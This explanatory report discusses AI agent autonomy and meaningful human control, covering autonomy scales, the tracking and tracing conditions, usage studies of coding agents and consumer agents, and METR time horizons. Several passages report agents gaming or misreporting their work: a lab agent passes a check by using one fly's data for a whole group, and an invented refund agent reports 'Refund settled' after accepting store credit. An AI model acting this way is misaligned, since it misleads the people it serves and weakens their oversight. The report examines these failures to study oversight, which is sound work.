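# AI autonomy in daily life to 2030 and meaningful human control over deployed systems

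## What autonomy and meaningful human control mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, filling in forms, sending messages or paying for things, whereas a chatbot only answers. Its autonomy is how much it does in use without a person deciding or confirming it. Meaningful human control is a standard that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. A system meets it when its behaviour follows the relevant human reasons and at least one person who understands the system can rightly answer for what it does. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers now also apply it to driverless cars, medical software and agents used for shopping and correspondence.

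Companies market these agents by promising users control. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an "agent mode" in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before any consequential action and they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh (2026) quote and dispute the announcement in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

An invented case helps show what they dispute. A customer sends back a $180 coat, hears nothing for three weeks, and tells her personal agent (one that acts for a private person across their accounts and apps) to chase the refund. The agent finds the order, writes to the shop twice and gets an offer of $180 in store credit. It accepts and reports the refund as settled. She would have refused, because she needs the money and does not plan to shop there again. The agent worked competently and nothing broke down in the ordinary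 sense, but it did something slightly different from what she wanted.

### Autonomy is a separate thing from capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent as compound software that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. Passi and Singh divide an agent into a language model that turns a goal into a plan and an action layer that uses tools to carry out the plan. In their account, the user hands over discretion along with the task. The customer never told her agent how to get the refund or what would count as one, so the agent had to decide both.

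Capability is how well an agent performs on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it freely for any given level of capability. A very strong model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one has high autonomy if it works through a narrow, simple task alone. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has little agency and a lot of autonomy. In the refund case, the developer could swap in a much better model without changing the agent's autonomy, or keep the model and reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring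 it to ask before accepting any offer.

An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), separates autonomy from capability less sharply, tying higher levels of autonomy to progress in general capability. The two views are partly compatible, since capability limits which levels of autonomy work well, but someone still has to choose a level. That choice may not be neutral. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards seamless completion over work that a user can inspect, which gives developers a reason to raise autonomy whenever a better model permits it.

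### Two scales

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

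This ladder rates a single decision by who picks the action, who can stop it, and who hears about it. The refund agent took the store credit and then told the customer, which puts the decision at level 7. If it had written "I will accept this tomorrow at noon unless you object", the decision would be at level 6. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their warning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work, still holds for agents.

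Feng and colleagues use a broader measure, the role the user plays over a whole task, and name their five levels after that role.

| User's role | What the user can do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps when called | Drafts a letter on request; she sends it and reads the reply |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit or take over any step | Writes to the shop while she looks for the receipt; she can take over the exchange |
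| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; can pause the agent but not take over | Asks her what she would settle for, then negotiates |
| Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Negotiates alone and asks her to confirm, if accepting an offer counts as consequential |
| Observer | Reads the log; can only switch the agent off | Accepts the credit; she learns of it from the log |

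(Readers who compare scales should watch the word "consultant". In the table from Morris and colleagues it names the role of the AI; here it names the role of the person.)

The "if" in the approver row matters a lot because, as Feng and colleagues admit, an agent may have trouble determining which actions are consequential. A developer might sell the refund agent as an approver-level product because it asks before every payment. But accepting store credit is not a payment, so the agent would do it without asking, and the customer would become an observer without having agreed to be one. Feng and colleagues also point out that when a user need only click once to let an agent proceed, its risks come close to those of an agent that never asks. Their scale describes an agent's design, which can differ a good deal from how people use it.

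### How the phrase came out of the weapons debate

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Critics of such weapons had three objections. They argued that machines of the near future would be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between fighters and civilians. They also argued that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions is wrong in principle, however well it performs. Finally, they warned that after a wrongful killing there might be nobody who could fairly be held responsible, a problem called a responsibility gap. The new phrase "meaningful human control" combined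 these objections into one demand, that humans and not computers should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so stay responsible for them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, regards avoiding responsibility gaps as the term's whole purpose.

Many governments and scholars could agree to the demand for meaningful human control, partly because nobody had spelled out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by observing that having a person present, or "in the loop", does little to ensure control. That person may lack the information or options to influence what happens, and may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Some writers held that control requires a human operator to make a decision close in time to each individual attack. Others thought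 that careful planning beforehand, under NATO's existing targeting procedures, would be enough.

### Tracking and tracing

To decide between these positions, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", from the philosophy of free will. The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who sees a good reason to help a stranger in the street but cannot go out because of agoraphobia fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machines through which people act as part of the mechanism, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

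The first condition is tracking. A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, where a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

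The refund agent can be tested the same way. A tester could give the same claim to two customers, one who needs cash and one who shops at the store every week and would be glad of the credit. If the agent accepts credit for both, it does not track this reason, and it serves the second customer well only by luck, just as the classifier was right about a husky on grass only by luck. The agent must also track facts about the world. If the shop's terms promised money back, an agent that tracked such facts would have used those terms. The condition does not require perfection. How reliably a system must respond depends on the stakes, and somebody has to set a threshold.

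The 2018 account requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. They may belong to a designer or a legislator as well as to the user, and they may be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. By the same logic, a refund agent that a retailer had quietly built to steer people towards store credit could be under excellent human control, though not the customer's.

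The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justly hold them accountable for it. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to choose well at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

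The requirement that one person combine both kinds of understanding is stricter than it looks, because it can go unmet even when nobody is careless or malicious. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer but overrate the weapon. The same could easily happen in the refund case. The developer's engineers know that the agent closes a claim once the shop offers the full amount, but assume that users will read the offers. The customer accepts that she must stand by what her agent agrees to, but believes that it interprets "refund" to mean money.

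Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the planners that a person can have control in the morally relevant sense even when time, space and any amount of machinery separate them from the effects. Unlike the planners, they think existing procedures are not enough, since a general may follow every rule and still not understand the weapon. They also note that people can gain control by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving driverless cars a separate lane when the cars cannot yet deal safely with cyclists. A customer who has told a reliable agent "money back to my card, nothing else" before going to bed has more control over what it writes overnight than one who wakes up and taps "approve".

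### Following the instruction and failing the person

Agents that work for days raise a problem that the 2018 account left open. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on a distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, and distal reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind it. For example, a self-driving car can brake, merge and yield correctly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

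Their main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings for sound reasons, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on her own students, because students tend to write at short notice. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would reject this pattern at once, but she couldn't detect it from any single refusal. She might as well do the correspondence herself if she has to review every action, and checking only the totals would show her the harm after it has happened.

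With this distinction, the refund agent passes the tracking test for the proximal reason but fails it for the distal one. The proximal reason was to recover the full amount, and the agent would have refused an offer of $90. The distal reason was that she needed money to spend elsewhere, but the agent would have acted the same way if she hadn't. Over a year of small claims, this behavior could leave several hundred dollars of her money tied up in shops she never visits, even if each acceptance is defensible by itself.

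She never told the agent why she wanted the refund, which is close to the point Baum and colleagues make. A human assistant picks up distal reasons from training and shared habits, and a manager can ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. People cannot rely on any of these channels with an agent, so they have to state their reasons beforehand, in a form that the agent can track and that they can revise when its record reveals something they had not thought to say.

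It is harder to say which distal reasons count. Baum and colleagues report Veluwenkamp's argument that a system must track the considerations that bear on the case, not merely the ones that move its user. But some of those considerations apply to everyone, so a system that tracks them is not tracking any particular person's reasons, and its link to a responsible person weakens. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's roles. The group leader, for example, has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as a supervisor. This works well for a professional, but seems less helpful for a shopper, whose roles supply few rules about store credit and who would therefore have to specify more herself.

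The agent could also have just asked her. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that tracking and tracing do not fully address problems that arise during an interaction. They propose adding "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They offer five draft criteria for it, which they had not yet tested on people when they wrote. An agent that stopped to ask "they are offering credit, is that all right?" would have done better on most of them.

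### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

Human oversight means people directing, watching, correcting or stopping a system. It may not amount to meaningful control. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. They name four conditions for effective oversight: people need to know what the system can and cannot do, see its actions, have the power to direct it, and intervene in time.

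In the refund case, knowledge means the customer understands beforehand that the agent may treat credit as a refund. Sight means she can find out that an offer of credit has arrived, not just that the case is "in progress". Power means she can use a setting or instruction to forbid the agent from accepting credit. Time means she learns of the offer before the agent accepts it. Passi and Singh stress that time depends on the other three conditions, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They find that developers nevertheless favour intervention over knowledge and sight, partly because an approval prompt (a request for a person's permission before the system takes a specific action) is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has been doing.

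Sight requires more than a complete log or a correct result. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who received that log would have had the full record but seen very little of what happened. A correct result doesn't prove much either. In a laboratory task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data to stand for the whole group, and by chance the numbers fell within the permitted margin. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps. Similarly, the report "Refund settled: $180" gives the right figure but is wrong about what the figure refers to.

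Even when all four conditions hold, people may not check the system's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because long success makes its user complacent. If the customer's agent has handled nineteen refunds properly, she will probably not open the report on the twentieth. So a better agent makes fewer mistakes, but its user may miss a larger share of them.

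### Before, during and after

People can control an agent at three points. Before it starts, they can set its goal and limits, which Passi and Singh call steering. While it runs, they can monitor it and step in. Afterwards, they can audit what it did. In the refund case, the user could tell the agent to accept only money, get an alert if the shop offers something else, and read the correspondence once the claim is closed, though by then the shop might not agree to reverse the credit.

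Baum and colleagues want most of the effort to go into the first and last of these. They would have the person set conditions in advance for when the agent must stop and hand a decision back, because close monitoring cancels the benefit of delegating and human attention drifts anyway. Passi and Singh report that research and products focus heavily on auditing. For agents, auditing can be the shallowest form of oversight when it covers only the final output. They regard steering as necessary but far from sufficient.

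The sharper disagreement is about who bears responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold the person who delegates morally answerable for what the agent does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They allow that responsibility may fall on different people depending on what went wrong, for example in how the software translated her instructions. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that others helped cause, and want developers and deployers to share the work. Much depends on how much chance the user really had to take precautions. If the refund agent had a clear setting for acceptable outcomes and the customer skipped it, the first view looks fair. If the product had no such setting and gave no hint that credit would count as an acceptable outcome, she had little real chance. Who must cover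 the $180 is a separate legal question.

### An objection to the phrase itself

The meaning of "meaningful human control" is not plain, though people often use the term as if it were. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Their own chapter shows how easily the meaning shifts. They summarise the 2018 account as a demand that humans have the final say over lethal choices. That sounds more like the view that every attack needs its own human decision, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven declined to adopt.

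Each word in "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. The human might be the developer, the deployer who uses the system in a service, the user, someone affected by the system, or a government. The control might be over the data that shaped the system, what it may read, what it may do, or where people may use it. "Meaningful" might describe the control, or it might restrict control to people competent to exercise it. A shop, a software company and a customer could each truthfully say that the refund agent was under meaningful human control and mean three different things.

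These concessions weaken the slogan more than the two conditions, which remain usable if one specifies whose reasons, which reason, which action, and who is in a position to answer for it. The customer controls the amount the refund agent will accept, but not the form of payment. One can test this narrow claim by running the agent twice on the same correspondence, once with a note that she wants cash and once with a note that credit will do, and checking whether its reply changes.

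## Finding out how much a deployed system does without a person

How much an agent does alone in daily use depends on its users as well as its software. By default, Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, only reads files and must ask before it edits one or runs a command. A user who switches on "auto-approve" lets it take many steps without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, therefore rates its autonomy anywhere from level 1 to level 4.

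According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so they don't measure how people use agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) instead proposes reading an agent's code and scoring features such as the actions it can take and the points where a person is involved. A reviewer can do this before release, without running the agent. But Claude Code's code, for example, would show only that an approval step exists, not whether a user had turned it off.

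### Four things to count

Suppose the refund agent's log shows that it made 60 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a page or sending a message) over three weeks. It wrote to the shop twice and accepted the credit, with no input from its owner in between.

| Measure | The refund agent's log | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time between human inputs | Ten minutes of work, spread over three weeks | How long the agent went without direction | How fast it works, and whether anyone was watching |
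| Share of sessions without approvals | All | Whether a person had to say yes beforehand | Whether people who say yes have read the request |
| Rate of interruption | Zero | How often people step in | How often they should have |
| Share of irreversible actions | 3 of 60, or 5% | How much nobody can take back | How much each action matters |

Running time is the easiest of these measures to misread. According to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026), the agent OpenClaw, which can operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, may need three to five minutes to log in to a system and export a report. An agent with a direct connection to the same system might need five seconds. Nobody intervenes in either case, but the slower agent looks at least 36 times as autonomous if autonomy is measured by running time.

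The last row has a different weakness, which is that its percentage doesn't measure harm. Two of the three irreversible actions were letters to the shop that did no harm, while the third cost the customer her $180 in cash. If the agent had read more web pages along the way, the percentage would have been lower but the damage would have been the same.

### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* applied versions of all four measures to the company's own customers. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. That sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only individual calls, not how they fitted together into a task.

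Anthropic measured running time by the "turn", which starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The growth was all in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because its user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

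Turn lengths in an outside dataset follow the same pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. For Claude Code, which supplied about 69% of the data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so the claim that "agents now work for an hour alone" is true of roughly one turn in a thousand.

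Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, which were the hardest to check. Perhaps this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

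Claude assigned these labels because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. The researchers checked the labels where they could. Labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, for instance when the agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. The 73% is therefore probably too high. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The 0.8% is also uncertain, because some of the actions were probably tests. Taken at face value, it comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of under a million.

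The figures cover one provider, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, which are common in coding. A company deciding whether to let an agent answer its customers can use Anthropic's method, but it should not expect the same numbers.

### Whether experienced users still oversee their agents

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience, rather than giving up oversight. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is somewhat plausible, since users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes from it that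 laws should not require a person to approve every action.

Users' reasons for interrupting weaken this point, though. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Part of the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% may come from impatience, or from users knowing what they want to do next.

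The auto-approval figures also have a selection problem. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more human input.

More importantly, neither rate measures how many mistakes got through. Suppose ten turns in a hundred contain a serious mistake. A new user who reviews each step and rejects half of the bad ones stops five. An experienced user who auto-approves everything but interrupts nine turns in a hundred, a third of them to correct something, stops three at most. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern Anthropic found, and they show how interruptions can go up while oversight gets worse.

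Baumann and colleagues offer a partial check. In their data, users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over time. Meanwhile the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the code went from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. If people made up for delegating more by interrupting more, one might expect the rate to have risen. (It is not a direct test, because the researchers tracked the calendar and not each user's experience.)

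They also counted how often users pushed back after the agent had finished, which Anthropic's two rates leave out. Users did so after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents produced remained in what users finally saved. These developers were clearly supervising the agents, but they did most of it at the end of a turn. That suits code, since a developer can run it and throw it away before anyone depends on it.

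The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The users in the Baumann study were a self-selected group, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Until someone explains the difference, relying on an agent to ask when it needs a person would be unwise.

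### Whether the models could handle more

Anthropic also claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so something other than capability must have been limiting them. It also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Finally, it cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours half of the time, whereas even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

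The METR comparison proves little, and Anthropic itself warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, and the 42-minute figure is the time the machine ran, so the same job could produce both. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that METR's tasks are comparatively clean and that many uses require success rates far above 50%. In their view, human completion time does not show how long an agent can safely be left unattended.

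The smooth growth is also ambiguous. It is consistent with users gradually learning to trust the tool, but people can trust a tool more than it deserves. The staff figures are better evidence that the trust is deserved, because results improved as people stepped in less. Still, the staff know the product unusually well, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Zhu and Cai distinguish between a system that chooses better actions, one that can reach more tools, and one whose work people can authorise, check and reverse more reliably. They find the first two better documented than the last. An overhang could easily exist in how well systems choose actions but not in how reliably people can check them. Consistent with this, Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner and found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of saved code when an agent had written nearly all of it,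 against 0.12 when people had written all of it. Delegation may not have caused the difference, since people may hand over whole projects when security matters less to them. But the difference is what one would expect if agents can write code alone for longer than anyone should leave it unchecked. Anthropic's claim is plausible as a description of what the models can do, but much less well supported as a reason to supervise them less.

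### What personal agents do in late 2026

Programmers were early users of agents, and companies now sell them to the general public. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain on 24 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that each user's Muse has its own isolated virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre, and that Meta promises an audit trail of every action. Muse reads the email and calendar that users connect, opens websites, fills in forms, negotiates and pays. It keeps working after users close the app and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval.

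In its British launch statement, Meta lists chasing a refund among the things Muse can do, so the story of the coat closely resembles a use that Meta already advertises. Meta says Muse asks before important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It would therefore ask the customer before emailing the shop, but whether it would ask before accepting store credit depends on whether that is an important action under its rules.

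Reporters have tested what Meta's AI agent, Muse, can do without a person. The Straits Times' *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* describes a test in which Muse watched the weather forecasts and sent reminders to take an umbrella. It also noticed a foreign trip in the reporter's calendar and flagged the visa requirements and digital arrival card. It booked a restaurant table easily but could not cancel the booking, because it tried to log in to an account that did not exist on the booking site. Bookings are normally reversible, but a person had to cancel this one. Muse also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* reports that a Yahoo Finance reporter found Muse sometimes made mistakes but generally worked well for average users. One reporter's test over an afternoon or a week is too small to establish a failure rate, but it can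 show what kinds of failure to look for.

The umbrella reminders also show a limit of the four measures. An agent that only reads weather information and sends reminders rates as extremely autonomous by running time if it runs for a month without human input. None of the measures records who started the task.

That matters more for Dots, the agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September for paying customers, mainly for use at work. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they can connect to over 4,000 apps and never stop working. When a Dot has no assigned task, it does research in the user's apps, but OpenAI restricts it to reading during that time. Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to send an invoice. The Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and submitted it once the tester approved. The tester was an approver on the scale of user roles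 from Feng and colleagues, yet the agent had chosen the task. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a trial by Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. His Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Newton was more impressed with it than with the other agents he had tried, but Dots stumbled a few times during OpenAI's live demonstration.

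OpenClaw, by contrast, began with few restrictions and no large company behind it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it in November 2025 as free, open-source software that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the early version acted without asking by default and woke every 30 minutes to look for scheduled work. Steinberger told AFP, in Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, that he had deliberately kept installation difficult so that people would stop and read about the risks. He has since joined OpenAI. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 came out in September 2026 with a simpler setup. Because people run OpenClaw on many separate machines with models from different companies, no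 single firm is likely to have a record of its use like the one Anthropic has for Claude Code.

### Downloads, regular use and finished tasks

News reports about these products mostly count downloads. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of 10.9 million downloads for Muse by 20 October, 10.2 million of them in the United States. Some of those downloads reflect promotion. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse took 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first part of October. For OpenClaw, the commonly cited figure is its number of stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had 247,000 by March, but starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it.

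Regular use is much lower. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, less than a quarter of its downloads, and that 30% of American users were still using it after seven days. Download counts also miss people who use Muse inside WhatsApp, as The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* points out. For OpenClaw, China Innovation Watch gives one figure that is closer to a measure of use, over 100,000 users on a single Chinese cloud service. Coding agents have a much more established user base. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

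None of these figures measures how many tasks an agent completed without help. Sensor Tower estimates downloads and use, and Meta's launch statement includes no completion rate. The Straits Times reports that Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and other large companies block outside agents from their sites, so some tasks will come back to the user however capable the agent is.

Someone trying out an agent can collect the missing number on a small scale. They would write down the result they want before each task, then count the task as complete only if the agent delivered that result without help and nobody had to repair it later. By this standard, the Singapore restaurant booking succeeded, but its cancellation and the coat refund failed.

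## Reading capability trends: how long AI can work unattended

The usual answer to how long an AI agent can work alone is a "time horizon" from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was five hours, which Anthropic used to argue that there is a deployment overhang. Time horizons are a good measure of how fast models are improving at software work, but a poor guide to how long anyone can leave an agent alone, mostly because unattended work needs a success rate far above 50%.

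### How METR builds a time horizon

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on more than a hundred tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which starts near 100% for tasks that take people seconds and drops towards zero for the longest ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

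success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon may consistently solve some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

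### The latest values, and why they are so uncertain

METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, plus or minus about 40 days. METR (2026) calculated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released from 2024 on, but part of the difference comes from a change in METR's set of tasks. With the earlier set, the figure was 109 days.

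Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling mistake. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20% and that results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

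Finding where the curve crosses 50% requires some tasks that the model solves and some that it doesn't. METR (2026) notes in a progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on the handful of hard tasks that remain, and METR had to guess how long many of those would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR warning that people should take the words "extremely noisy" at face value.

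On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The earlier numbers, 12 hours in February and a doubling every four months, also imply a horizon of 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. But the February figure is so uncertain that the agreement could easily be luck.

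### From 50% to a success rate someone could rely on

Suppose a personal agent runs ten errands a day. At 50% success, it gets five wrong each day. At 80% it gets two wrong each day, and at 99% it gets about three wrong each month. Most people would keep checking its work until it came close to 99%, and perhaps after that if a single mistake could be expensive.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants the figure has to work it out from the shape of the curve.

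Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks, because it would have to get through 12 hours of work twice. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of steps, where an agent that fails one step and cannot recover fails the whole task.

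Rearranging the formula gives t = h × log₂(1/p), where t is the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate p and h is its 50% horizon. For 99%, the logarithm is about 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is roughly a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would manage tasks of 3 hours 52 minutes at 80%, 1 hour 49 minutes at 90%, and about 10 minutes at 99%.

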